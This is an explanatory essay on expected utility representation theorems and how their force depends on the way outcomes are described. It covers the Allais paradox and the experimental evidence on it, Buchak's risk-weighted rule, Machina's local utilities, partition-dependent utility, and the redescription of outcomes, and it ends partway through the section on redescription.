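# Expected utility theorems and outcomes that depend on context: how far they justify a single utility function

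## What do expected utility theorems prove, and what counts as an outcome?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when it is unsure what its choices will bring. The theory assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome. To evaluate an option, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products. The agent should prefer the option with the larger sum. Economists use the theory to model insurance and investment, and many philosophers think it describes what it is to pursue one's ends sensibly, whatever those ends are.

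No instrument measures utility, so the modern theory derives it from preferences. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated a few axioms for preferences between risky options. If an agent's preferences satisfy them, the agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. This result is a representation theorem, which is a proof that a numerical rule of a given form describes any preferences that satisfy given axioms. Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 derives probabilities as well as utilities from preferences between acts, and the Jeffrey–Bolker theorem uses preferences between propositions. What any of these theorems establishes about an actual agent depends a good deal on what counts as an outcome, meaning something the agent might end up with.

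### Preferences, lotteries and mixtures

An agent weakly prefers A to B when it considers A at least as desirable as B. It strictly prefers A to B when it weakly prefers A to B but not B to A, and it is indifferent between them when it weakly prefers each to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) distinguishes two interpretations of preference. Many economists identify preference with choice, or with a disposition to choose, while most philosophers who work on decision theory take it to be a judgement that explains the choice.

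An outcome is what the agent ends up with, under whatever description the theory uses, such as a sum of money, a holiday or a ruined omelette. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as 500 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. A sure outcome is a lottery that gives that outcome probability 1. A mixture of two lotteries L and M, written pL + (1 − p)M, is the lottery that yields L with probability p and M with probability 1 − p.

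A mixture of lotteries can be described as a gamble in two stages, where one draw decides which lottery the agent faces and a second draw settles that lottery. If lotteries are simply probability distributions, however, this gamble is the same object as a single-stage gamble with the same overall probabilities. For example, a half chance of playing a lottery with a 0.8 chance of 500 is the same lottery as a 0.4 chance of 500. Someone who enjoys or dreads the suspense of a second draw might prefer one to the other, but that preference can't be represented in the theorem's framework. The set-up therefore restricts what preferences may depend on before any axiom is introduced.

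### The axioms and the theorem

In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) presents, the axioms are these, for all lotteries L, M and N:

- Completeness: the agent weakly prefers L to M, or M to L (or both).
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers L to M and M to N, it weakly prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if the agent weakly prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between M and the mixture pL + (1 − p)N.
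- Substitution (most authors say "independence"): for every p above 0 and up to 1, the agent weakly prefers L to M if and only if it weakly prefers pL + (1 − p)N to pM + (1 − p)N.

Completeness holds automatically if preference means choice, since the agent must do something. It is more demanding if preference means judgement, because an agent may have no view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people reach the age of sixty. Continuity implies that a small enough risk of death is worth taking for a chance of winning 10 dollars. Some people find this false, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory points out that the same people will cross a road to pick up a 10-dollar note.

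The theorem depends most on the substitution axiom, which has also been criticized the most. The axiom was not on the original 1944 list. According to *The Early Debates*, a page on HET Website about the history of economic thought, Jacob Marschak in 1950 and Paul Samuelson in 1952 proposed it independently, and Edmond Malinvaud then showed that the 1944 axioms already implied it. Early critics objected that it ignores how goods complement each other. Suppose that one travel agency offers a ticket to Paris and another a ticket to London, and that both now add a 20 per cent chance of vouchers for London theatres. The vouchers would make the London agency more attractive if they came with the ticket, but in a mixture the customer who gets the vouchers gets no ticket. The axiom concerns prizes that exclude one another, and the usual argument for it rests on this. If N comes up, it does not matter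 whether the alternative was L or M, and if N does not come up, only L and M are left to compare.

The theorem needs the "if and only if" in the axiom. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory states only one direction, that a weak preference for L over M carries over to the mixtures, and this is too weak. Suppose an agent ranks 500 for sure above everything else and is indifferent between all the other lotteries over 500 and 0, so that a 99 per cent chance of 500 is no better to it than 0 for certain. Its preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy continuity because every lottery is as good as one of the two extremes. They also satisfy the one-way axiom, since mixing can turn a strict preference into indifference but never reverses a preference. Yet no utility function fits this agent, because the function would have to give 500 a higher number than 0 while giving a half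 chance of 500 the same expectation as 0. The two-way axiom rules the agent out, because indifference between the mixtures would require indifference between 500 and 0.

With the axioms in that form, the theorem is that an agent's preferences over the lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that, for any lotteries L and M, the agent weakly prefers L to M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). EU(L) is the expected utility of L. If L has outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, then EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

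The function is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant gives a function that represents the same preferences, and no other change does. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32, is a transformation of this kind. Denti's (2015) lecture notes, *Expected Utility*, give a short proof. Suppose the agent strictly prefers x to y, ranks z somewhere between them, and is indifferent between z and a mixture with probability λ of x and 1 − λ of y. Then every function that represents the preferences by expectation must give z a value that is a fraction λ of the way from the value of y to the value of x. The values that two such functions give to x and y therefore fix the multiplier and constant that convert one function into the other. The same method works for outcomes better than x or worse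 than y.

This leaves utility with less content than the everyday word suggests. For a single agent, the relative sizes of differences in utility are meaningful. But a utility of zero does not mean that an outcome is worthless, and nothing justifies comparing one agent's numbers with another's. Even the claim about differences depends on choosing to write the ranking as an expectation. If all the expected utilities are positive, squaring them leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged, as HET Website observes, but the squares are no longer probability-weighted sums of utilities. Decision theorists therefore disagree about whether u measures something real in the agent, such as strength of desire, or is only a convenient summary of its preferences, and the theorem is compatible with both views.

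### Calibrating a utility function

An example with three sums of money, 0, 100 and 500, shows what each axiom contributes. Suppose an agent strictly prefers more money to less. We can set u(0) = 0 and u(500) = 1, because the uniqueness result allows any two numbers in the right order. Continuity then guarantees that some chance of 500, with 0 otherwise, is exactly as good to the agent as 100 for sure. If that chance is 0.8, then u(100) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

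So far, 0.8 describes only one indifference, between 100 for certain and a 0.8 chance of 500. The substitution axiom extends this to other lotteries. Suppose a lottery gives a 0.5 chance of 100, and 0 otherwise. The axiom lets us replace the 100 with a 0.8 chance of 500, so the agent must be indifferent between the original lottery and a 0.5 chance of getting a 0.8 chance of 500, which is a 0.4 chance of 500 overall. The expected utility formula gives the same number, since 0.5 × u(100) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

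Without substitution, the agent could find the half chance of 100 only as good as a 0.3 chance of 500. The earlier indifference requires u(100) = 0.8, but the new one requires 0.5 × u(100) = 0.3, and so u(100) = 0.6. No single value of u(100) meets both requirements, so the agent is not maximising the expectation of any function of 0, 100 and 500. It can still rank all the lotteries completely and transitively, and its pattern is easy to understand: it places extra value on certainty, and that extra value disappears when neither option is certain. Many people show a pattern of this kind when they choose between the lotteries that Maurice Allais devised in 1953.

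For an agent who does obey the axiom, the same swap works on every lottery over the three sums. A lottery with a 0.2 chance of 500, a 0.5 chance of 100 and a 0.3 chance of 0 is as good as a 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 chance of 500. A 0.7 chance of 100, with 0 otherwise, is as good as a 0.56 chance of 500. Substitution also implies that a larger chance of 500 is better than a smaller one, so the agent must prefer the first lottery. The general proof likewise reduces each lottery to an equivalent chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, and compares those chances.

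The example also shows that the theory allows strong aversion to risk. The agent accepts 100 in place of a gamble worth 400 on average. A utility function can express this by flattening out as money increases, so that 100 is four fifths of the way up the utility scale even though it is only a fifth of 500. It cannot express the premium for certainty, which depends on the lottery as a whole and not on any of the sums in it.

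### How finely to describe an outcome

The arithmetic above treated 0 as the same outcome whether the agent had lost a gamble it was very likely to win or one it was likely to lose. The theorem doesn't require this. Its proof starts with a set of outcomes and a preference relation over the lotteries on that set, and it works however coarsely or finely the outcomes are described. A plain outcome, such as 0, 100 or a slice of cake, leaves out the context in which the agent gets it. A context-laden outcome includes that context, as in "nothing, after turning down a sure gain".

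According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rivals to expected utility, most contemporary decision theorists let an outcome include any fact about the agent's situation that matters to the agent. Strictly, then, a sum of money stands for the agent's total fortune, and other outcomes stand for the entire world the agent is in. In practice, theorists leave out these full descriptions when the decision will not change the surrounding facts. This shortcut is reasonable unless the facts that matter include facts about the decision itself, such as what else was on offer or what might have happened.

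Suppose both travel agencies replace the theatre vouchers with a 20 per cent chance of seeing a film set in Paris. By the substitution axiom, a customer who prefers Paris to London should still choose the Paris agency. But watching a film about Paris just after failing to win a trip there may be miserable, while the same film may be quite pleasant for someone who has only missed London, so the customer could reasonably switch to the London agency. This switch violates the axiom if the outcome is simply "the film". But if "the film, after missing Paris" and "the film, after missing London" are separate outcomes, the two lotteries no longer share a component, and the axiom does not apply to the pair.

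Context can cause the same difficulty in choices that involve no risk. The usual illustrations are two cases from *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen 1993), which *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) sets out formally. In one, a guest chooses a slice of cake from a plate before somebody else does. The slices are x, y and z, from smallest to largest. She takes y when all three are on the plate, but x when only x and y are. To be polite, she leaves the largest slice and takes the next largest.

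In the other case an acquaintance invites someone to his home for tea. She can go and have tea (x) or stay away (y), and she chooses to go. Then he mentions that she could also have cocaine (z). With x, y and z all available, she stays away.

Both choosers violate contraction consistency, which economists also call Chernoff's condition or Sen's property α. It requires an agent who chooses an option from a menu to choose it again from any smaller menu that still contains it. The guest chooses y from {x, y, z} but x from {x, y}. The person with the invitation likewise stays away when all three options are open but goes when there are only two.

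When the condition fails in this way, no preference relation over the plain options can account for the choices. The guest's behaviour with two slices would require her to rank x strictly above y, and her behaviour with three would require her to rank y at least as high as x. Baccelli and Mongin stress that this failure is more basic than intransitivity, because there must be a relation before one can ask whether it is transitive. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes that an agent's preference between two options is the same whatever else is available, and these two people violate that assumption when outcomes are described plainly.

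Hardly anybody would call either of them irrational, but the reasons differ. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) offers a useful way to distinguish the two cases. The person with the invitation does not want to spend the afternoon with a drug user, a concern that one can state without mentioning the menu. The menu matters only because it gives her evidence about her host. The paper finds the same structure in an older example from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa (1957), in which a diner offered steak or fish orders fish, then switches to steak on learning that the kitchen also has frog's legs and snails. The diner takes these dishes as a sign of a good restaurant, and trusts only a good restaurant to cook steak well.

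Ordinary expected utility theory can accommodate cases like these, because going to tea was always a gamble on what the host is like. Suppose that tea with a respectable host has utility 1, staying away 0.6, and tea with a drug user 0. If she begins 90 per cent confident that he is respectable, going has an expected utility of 0.9, so she goes. The offer of cocaine brings her confidence close to zero, so she stays away. Her utilities are the same in both cases, and the only detail added to the outcomes is what the host is like.

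The cake case cannot be repaired this way, because the guest already has all the information she could want and her rule depends on the other slices. To give her a stable preference, we have to include the menu in the outcome. If the slices are described by rank, she takes the second-largest both times, as contraction consistency requires. If the outcomes are described as "x for her, leaving y" and so on, the small and large plates share no outcomes, so the condition does not restrict her choices across them. Sen, who recommended neither approach, concluded that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without looking outside them, to the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Bhattacharyya and colleagues build a general framework that restores formal consistency in cases like his, but they concede that his point still stands. That seems right, since we can pick the description that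 makes the guest consistent only if we know she is being polite.

### Existence and rationality

The theorem shows that, for a given set of outcomes, an agent's preferences maximise the expectation of some utility function if and only if they satisfy the four axioms. The same behaviour can satisfy the axioms for one set of outcomes and violate them for another, as with the traveller who dreads the film.

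The other question is whether rationality requires preferences that have such a function. The theorem doesn't settle this. If someone violates the substitution axiom, it follows that no utility function fits her preferences, but not that she is making a mistake. Showing that she is takes a further argument. It may defend the formula directly, for instance by claiming that those who follow it do better in the long run, or it may defend the axioms, as self-evident or as consequences of taking suitable means to one's ends. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, holds that one can defend each axiom by showing how an agent who violates it could trade its way, step by step, into a needless loss. Any such argument also needs a view about outcomes. We can't tell whether the traveller has violated an axiom until we decide whether "the film, after missing Paris" and "the film, after missing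 London" are one outcome or two.

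## What is left of a utility function when the substitution axiom fails?

The best-known challenge to the substitution axiom, which the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1952 and published in 1953, uses only sums of money and stated probabilities. A person chooses between lotteries A and B, and then between lotteries C and D. The prizes are in millions of old francs. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues put the 100 million franc prize at about 3.25 million of today's dollars in *How Real is Hypothetical?* (2024).

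| Lottery | Chance of 0 | Chance of 100 | Chance of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| D | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

Allais expected very prudent people to choose A over B and D over C. No utility function on money has expectations that agree with both choices. If A is better than B, then u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0). Subtracting 0.89u(100) from each side leaves

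0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

If D is better than C, then 0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0). Subtracting 0.89u(0) from each side leaves

0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100),

which contradicts the earlier line. The contradiction arises whatever numbers u assigns to the three sums, so it does not help to suppose that the person values money in some unusual way.

To see how the substitution axiom applies, let L be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of 500 and a 1/11 chance of 0. Then B is a 0.11 chance of L and a 0.89 chance of 100, while A is a 0.11 chance of 100 and a 0.89 chance of 100. Replacing the 0.89 chance of 100 with a 0.89 chance of 0 turns A into C and B into D. The axiom therefore requires both choices to follow the person's preference between 100 and L. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, points out that this reasoning also requires the assumption that two-stage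 gambles reduce to one-stage lotteries. Someone who rejects that assumption could choose A and D without violating the axiom. Most decision theorists still blame the axiom, and Mongin suspects they do so largely for convenience, since rival theories are easier to build if the assumption stays.

### Allais's reasons

Allais explained the pattern mainly by certainty. Only A guarantees a fortune, so a very prudent person takes it. With either C or D she will probably get nothing, so she may as well choose D for its higher average gain, which is 50 million compared with 11 million for C.

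Another reason he gave, when discussing a related example, was that the chances in a lottery complement one another. An 11 per cent chance of 100 million completes a guarantee if the other 89 per cent also pays 100 million, but is a long shot if the rest pays nothing. Mongin doubts that people think this way while choosing, because it means comparing A with C, which are never offered together. But the argument applies more widely than the appeal to certainty, since chances can complement one another even when no option is safe. It also directly contradicts the usual defence of the axiom, which is that a person may ignore whatever the two options have in common.

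Mongin argues that Allais meant the choices to challenge the claim that a rational person must maximise expected utility, whereas most textbooks present them as evidence that people do not in fact maximise it. At a conference in Paris in May 1952, Samuelson called the theory "rather insignificant" as an account of real behaviour and defended it as a norm. Marschak largely agreed, Savage conceded much of this, and only Milton Friedman made a sustained case for the theory as a description. Allais had little reason to refute a descriptive claim that most of his opponents had already given up. On his definition, rationality requires an ordering of the options, the use of objective probabilities where they exist, and a preference for lotteries that offer a better chance of reaching every level of gain. These requirements are too weak to imply the substitution axiom. To persuade people who preferred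 a stronger definition, he pointed to how careful, numerate people choose. Savage was one such person. On the fringes of the conference, Allais gave him at least one problem of this type, and Savage's answers violated expected utility.

Mongin separates the claim that a rational person may depart from expected utility from the claim that some rational people must. He thinks that certainty and complementarity support only the weaker claim, since consistency neither requires nor rules out a taste for certainty. Supporting the stronger claim would take people who choose by general rules they are prepared to defend, and a few experimenters looked for such people in the 1970s. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed subjects an argument for each side and then let them choose again; 17 out of 29 chose Allais's way. When other subjects rated the arguments before choosing, their ratings tended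 to favour Allais, but their choices mostly fitted expected utility. These small samples and mixed results cannot settle what rationality requires, but they do count against Savage's remark in Paris that nobody would deliberately violate his principles.

### How common the pattern is

Allais polled about a hundred people in 1952, and 46 per cent of them violated expected utility on these choices. Mongin reports rates between 27 and 61 per cent for five studies from 1968 to 1979. The highest rate comes from Kahneman and Tversky, who offered a choice between 2,400 for sure and a gamble with a best prize of 2,500, so people could gain at most 100 more by taking the risk.

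Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko later reanalysed 81 experiments in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022) and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". The manuscript version of their paper, which counts 83 experiments, lists how often people chose A and D and how often they chose the reverse pair, B and C. The rows below come from experiments by John Conlisk (the first two), Huck and Müller (the next three), and Baillon and colleagues (the rest). Everyone else in each sample chose consistently with expected utility.

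| Set-up | People | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical millions, students | 236 | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Hypothetical millions, lotteries described in three steps | 212 | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Hypothetical millions, Dutch public | 401 | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Real prizes up to 28 dollars, Dutch public | 524 | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Real prizes up to 28 dollars, students | 74 | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Real prizes up to 23 dollars; B has a 0.20 chance of the best prize and 0.25 of nothing | 155 | 3.2% | 56.2% |

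The three-step version matters for the dispute about rationality because most of the violations in Allais's direction disappear when the description separates the stages of the gamble. A defender of the axiom can take this as a sign that the plain version confused people. But the staged description may also draw attention away from the lottery as a whole, which Allais thought a prudent person should consider.

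The last row shows that the pattern can reverse. Allais moved 0.11 of probability from the middle prize, nearly all of it to the top one. In experiments that divide the probability about evenly between the best prize and nothing, the reverse pattern is often the more common violation. Many of these experiments used real money, which helps explain why, over all the data, Allais's pattern is about three times as frequent as its reverse when prizes are hypothetical, but slightly less frequent than its reverse when they are real.

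Small prizes are a poor test of Allais's idea in any case, because he had life-changing sums in mind. Gneezy and colleagues gave the choices to 955 students in Nairobi, where large prizes are affordable. When the middle prize was a real 100 Kenyan shillings, 14.8 per cent took A over B and 5.1 per cent took C over D, a gap of 9.8 percentage points before rounding. When the prizes were 100 times as large, so that the best was worth four or five months' income to a typical participant, the two figures rose to 56.0 and 31.8 per cent, and the gap to 24.1 points. Each person with real stakes made only one choice, so the gap measures violations in the group, not in any individual. Among those who made both choices for large hypothetical prizes, 38.4 per cent chose A and D, and 7.5 per cent chose B and C.

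Random error could produce some violations of a second type, also due to Allais, called the common ratio effect. People prefer a sure prize to a risky larger one, but switch when the experimenter scales down both chances by the same factor. Scaling down also brings the options closer in expected utility. If random fluctuations in people's valuations stay the same size, they then decide more choices, and the group moves towards an even split even though nobody's underlying preference has changed. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, therefore count the effect only when the majority choice switches. By that test, 41 per cent of 143 earlier studies show the effect and 7 per cent show the reverse. In a recent experiment with a wider range of prizes and probabilities, the figures were 10 per cent each way, so the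 lotteries that experimenters usually choose account for part of the earlier pattern. The four lotteries in Allais's table avoid this problem because the difference in expected utility between A and B equals the difference between C and D, so additive noise of the same size would leave the two safe options equally popular.

### Two kinds of caution

Expected utility theory already allows for caution through a utility function that flattens out as money increases. Economists call such a function concave.

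Concavity can explain choosing A, but not choosing both A and D. If u(0) = 0 and u(500) = 1, then A beats B only if u(100) is above 10/11 (about 0.909), and D beats C only if u(100) is below it. Someone with u(100) = 0.95 is cautious enough to choose A, but must also choose C. Someone with u(100) = 0.5 chooses B and D.

The textbook chapter *Risk* argues that valuing extra money less and disliking risk are different attitudes. A person might value each extra penny less and still love gambling, or value every penny equally and still avoid risk. This is hard to dispute as psychology, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory cannot separate the two attitudes in choices over money, because it represents caution only through the curvature of u. The substitution axiom allows any curvature, but it rules out making an outcome's weight depend on what else the lottery might yield.

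### Buchak's rule

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), defends a rule on which that second kind of caution is rational. Risk-weighted expected utility keeps probabilities and a utility function, and adds a risk function r. This function takes the chance of doing at least as well as some outcome and returns a weight. It never decreases as the chance rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If x₁, …, xₙ are a lottery's outcomes from worst to best, the value of the lottery is

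u(x₁) + r(chance of x₂ or better) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(chance of xₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The sum starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since the agent will get at least that, and adds each step up in utility, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. When r(p) = p, the rule gives expected utility. For known probabilities, the rule has the same form as rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982.

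Now let r(p) = p², and let the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 be 0, 0.5 and 1. The four lotteries get these values:

- A: 0.5
- B: 0.99² × 0.5 + 0.10² × 0.5 = 0.49505
- C: 0.11² × 0.5 = 0.00605
- D: 0.10² × 0.5 + 0.10² × 0.5 = 0.01

The agent prefers A to B and D to C, as Allais expected. Moving from A to B or from C to D adds a 0.10 chance of the step from 100 to 500, which is worth 0.005. Each move also lowers the chance of getting at least 100 by 0.01, but the resulting loss in value differs. From A to B, the weight on that chance falls from 1 to 0.9801, a loss of 0.00995. From C to D, it falls from 0.0121 to 0.01, a loss of only 0.00105. This difference illustrates Allais's complementarity and requires no special bonus for certainty.

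The pattern also occurs with values other than 0.5 for the middle prize. Gneezy and colleagues derive the general condition: with u(0) = 0, the ratio u(500)/u(100) must be above r(0.11)/r(0.10) and below 1 + (1 − r(0.99))/r(0.10). For the squared function, these limits are 1.21 and 2.99. For r(p) = p, both limits are 1.1, so no ratio satisfies the condition. The same condition could explain the effect of stakes in Nairobi. For small prizes, five times the money may be worth nearly five times as much to a student, which puts the ratio above 2.99 and makes B and D the better options. As the prizes grow, the ratio falls and A becomes better than B, with no change in r.

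As a description of people, though, the squared function fails in at least two ways. It cannot produce the common ratio effect, because squaring scales both options down by the same factor. It also cannot produce the reverse pattern, B and C, because, like any function that gets steeper as probability rises, it makes losing a hundredth of probability matter more near certainty than at lower probabilities. Other risk functions do better on one or the other of these patterns, but the reversals found in experiments are a reason not to treat any single shape as the one that describes people.

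The violation can also be numerically small. If half of B's 1 per cent chance of nothing went to the prize of 100 instead, the agent with the squared function would prefer B. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) contains a similar result for cumulative prospect theory, a rank-dependent theory of choice. Shifting the mixture probabilities by 0.02 is enough to reconcile the Allais choices with an approximate version of the substitution axiom, but only for those four lotteries, not for the theory's rankings in general.

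Buchak's rule has its own representation theorem for acts, whose outcomes depend on which state of the world is actual. Savage's theorem for acts relies on the sure-thing principle, under which the preference between two acts does not depend on the states where they give the same outcome. Buchak replaces this principle with a weaker requirement that restricts certain comparisons to acts whose outcomes order the states the same way from worst to best. If an agent's preferences satisfy her axioms, her rule represents them with exactly one probability function, exactly one risk function, and a utility function u that is unique up to positive affine transformation.

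So this agent has a utility function over plain outcomes, and it is as unique as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but it is less directly connected to her choices between lotteries. An observer might try to measure u(100) by finding the chance of 500 that she considers as good as 100 for sure. With the squared risk function that chance is about 0.707, because 0.707² is 0.5. The observer would then set u(100) at 0.707, whereas Buchak's theorem gives 0.5. Expected utility calculated with his figure predicts her choices correctly whenever each lottery offers one prize or nothing. But it gives B an expected utility of 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.707, or about 0.729, which is more than the 0.707 for A, so it wrongly predicts that she will choose B.

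### A utility function for each lottery

In 1982 the economist Mark Machina showed how much of expected utility analysis survives without assuming a particular rule such as Buchak's. Suppose a function V assigns higher numbers to lotteries the agent prefers and changes smoothly as the probabilities change. Close to any one lottery, V is nearly linear in the probabilities, and an expectation is a function that is linear in the probabilities. The agent therefore ranks small changes to that lottery almost as if she were maximising the expectation of a local utility function, which may differ from one lottery to another.

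The agent with the squared risk function shows how this works. If a lottery over the three sums has a chance q of 0 and a chance s of 500, its value is V = 0.5(1 − q)² + 0.5s². The slopes of V give the local utilities: 0 for the sum 0, 1 − q for 100, and 1 − q + s for 500. Halfway between A and B, q is 0.005 and s is 0.05, so 100 has a utility of 0.995 and 500 a utility of 1.045. That puts 100 about 0.952 of the way up the scale from 0 to 500. Halfway between C and D, the same calculation puts it at about 0.677. The dividing line between the safe and the risky option is 0.909 for both pairs, and so she plays safe between A and B and takes the risk between C and D. (Here V is quadratic, so the local function at the midpoint ranks each pair exactly.)

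Familiar results then carry over if their conditions hold for every local function. If all the local functions rise with money, the agent always prefers a better chance of more money. If all of them are concave, she dislikes spreading out the prizes without changing their average. Machina conjectured that local functions become more cautious as lotteries improve, which fits the step from 0.677 to 0.952. This conjecture is an assumption beyond smoothness, and the experiments in which choosing B and C is the common violation count against it.

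### A utility function for each class of lotteries

A coarser approach divides lotteries into classes and gives each class its own utility function. A lottery's value is its expected utility under its class's function, and the agent uses these values to compare lotteries from different classes. *Partition Dependent Expected Utility* (Scholz and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) studies rankings of this form.

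Allais's pattern is easy to produce this way. Suppose one class contains all lotteries with no chance of 0, and a second contains the rest. In the first class, let 100 have a utility of 0.8 and 500 a utility of 1. In the second, let 0, 100 and 500 have utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1. A is then worth more than B (0.8 against 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.7 = 0.723), while D is worth more than C (0.10 against 0.077). Unlike the squared risk function, this amounts to a bonus for certainty, since the utility of 100 drops from 0.8 to 0.7 if there is any chance of 0. Scholz and Troccoli Moretti cite a related model by Gilboa and colleagues, which sets apart lotteries with no risk of an unacceptable outcome.

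Their main theorem covers classes that contain every mixture of their own members. Within each class, the substitution axiom and a form of continuity must hold. Across classes, the theorem needs an axiom called parallel classes. Suppose p and p′ belong to one class and q and q′ to another, and the agent is indifferent between p and q and between p′ and q′. Then she must be indifferent between any mixture of p and p′ and the mixture of q and q′ in the same proportions. Without this condition, each class might have its own scale, and we couldn't compare 0.8 in one with 0.723 in another. The remaining axioms make the ranking complete and transitive and allow numbers to represent it.

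The utility functions for different classes must therefore share a scale, but they need not assign the same utility to any outcome. How firmly the scale is fixed depends on how the classes overlap in the ranking. Scholz and Troccoli Moretti call a class full-dimensional if, roughly, one can shift probability a little in any direction among its outcomes without leaving the class. If every class is full-dimensional, and every lottery that is neither best nor worst ranks strictly between two members of some class, the functions are unique up to a single positive affine transformation applied to all of them. The two classes in the example meet both conditions. If some classes ranked wholly above all the others, one could rescale their functions separately.

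Continuity can force the utilities in the two classes to agree more closely. In the example, 100 for certain has utility 0.8, while a lottery that gives 100 with probability 0.999, and 0 otherwise, has utility just under 0.7. If small changes in probability can never make the ranking jump, 100 must have the same utility in both classes, and so must 500. The agent would then be an ordinary expected utility maximiser and could not choose both A and D.

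The choice of classes is therefore an important part of any such theory. Scholz and Troccoli Moretti note that if every lottery is a class of its own, one can assign every outcome in a lottery the value of that lottery. The lottery's expected utility then trivially equals that value, so the model fits any ranking that numbers can represent. The claim that an agent has a different utility function for each lottery has no content until something limits how the functions vary, as smoothness does in Machina's theory.

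### Ranking without an expectation

The Allais chooser with the squared risk function has no single utility function in the sense that no assignment of numbers to 0, 100 and 500 has expectations that rank the lotteries as she does. V does give each lottery a number that matches her ranking. No such function exists for the guest with the cake, whose choices fit no ranking of the plain slices. But rescaling V would not turn it into an expected utility, because ranking by expected utility always satisfies the substitution axiom, and her ranking violates it.

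This conclusion holds when outcomes are described only as sums of money. It could change if winning nothing after refusing a guaranteed fortune counted as a different outcome from winning nothing after a long shot. Under the money-only description, the utility of 100 does not determine how much a chance of winning 100 adds to the value of a lottery. That also depends on the rest of the lottery and how the agent responds to it, which may be represented by a risk function, a family of local utilities or a division into classes.

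## Can describing outcomes more finely restore the substitution axiom?

A person who chooses A and D from Allais's lotteries might say that she would never forgive herself for winning nothing in B, because she could have had a guaranteed 100 million. She would mind little if she won nothing in D, since she was probably going to win nothing anyway. So the two zeros are different outcomes for her. If we relabel the zero in B as "0 with regret" and leave the zero in D alone, her choices no longer violate the substitution axiom.

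Before the relabelling, the axiom required both choices to follow her preference between 100 for sure and the lottery L, which gives a 10/11 chance of 500 and a 1/11 chance of 0. After it, B contains a different lottery, L⁺, which has a 1/11 chance of "0 with regret" instead. She can consistently prefer L to 100 and 100 to L⁺, and an ordinary utility function fits her choices. If 0, 100 and 500 have utilities of 0, 0.85 and 1, D is worth 0.10 and C 0.0935, so she takes D. She also takes A over B as long as "0 with regret" has a utility below −0.65. This threshold depends on the utility of 100. It would be −0.1 if that utility were 0.9, so a mild regret would be enough, but −4.5 if it were 0.5.

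Philosophers usually present the move with a table that goes back to Savage, in which one of a hundred numbered balls settles every lottery.

| Lottery | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Here the sure-thing principle takes the place of the substitution axiom. A and B give the same outcome on balls 12–100, and so do C and D. The preference between A and B, like that between C and D, should therefore depend only on balls 1–11, where A matches C and B matches D. If B gives "0 with regret" on ball 11, it no longer matches D, and the principle does not apply. Baccelli and Mongin point out that the sure-thing principle is a different axiom, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries are defined without balls or other states. They accept the change because it is so common, but it matters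 for regret.

Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, trace the relabelling to Howard Raiffa (1968), who described it without endorsing it. They explain that Raiffa thought people who choose A and D are making a mistake and should correct it. He complained that the relabelling adds flexibility, but then "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky (1975) went further, writing that if nothing constrains the description of outcomes, one can always interpret them so that the axioms hold, and then "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

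### Why unlimited redescription leaves nothing to violate

Tversky's claim has a short proof. Take any agent with a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that numbers can represent, so that V(L) ≥ V(M) exactly when she weakly prefers L to M. Let the description of an outcome include the lottery it came from, and write (x, L) for getting x from L. Now set u(x, L) = V(L) for every x that L might yield. If L yields x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its expected utility is

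p₁u(x₁, L) + … + pₙu(xₙ, L) = (p₁ + … + pₙ)V(L) = V(L).

So she ranks lotteries by expected utility whatever her ranking was, even if she prefers a small chance of 500 to a large one or prefers lotteries with more prizes. This is the same trick as putting every lottery in its own class in Scholz and Troccoli Moretti's model, except that we now present it as a richer description of outcomes.

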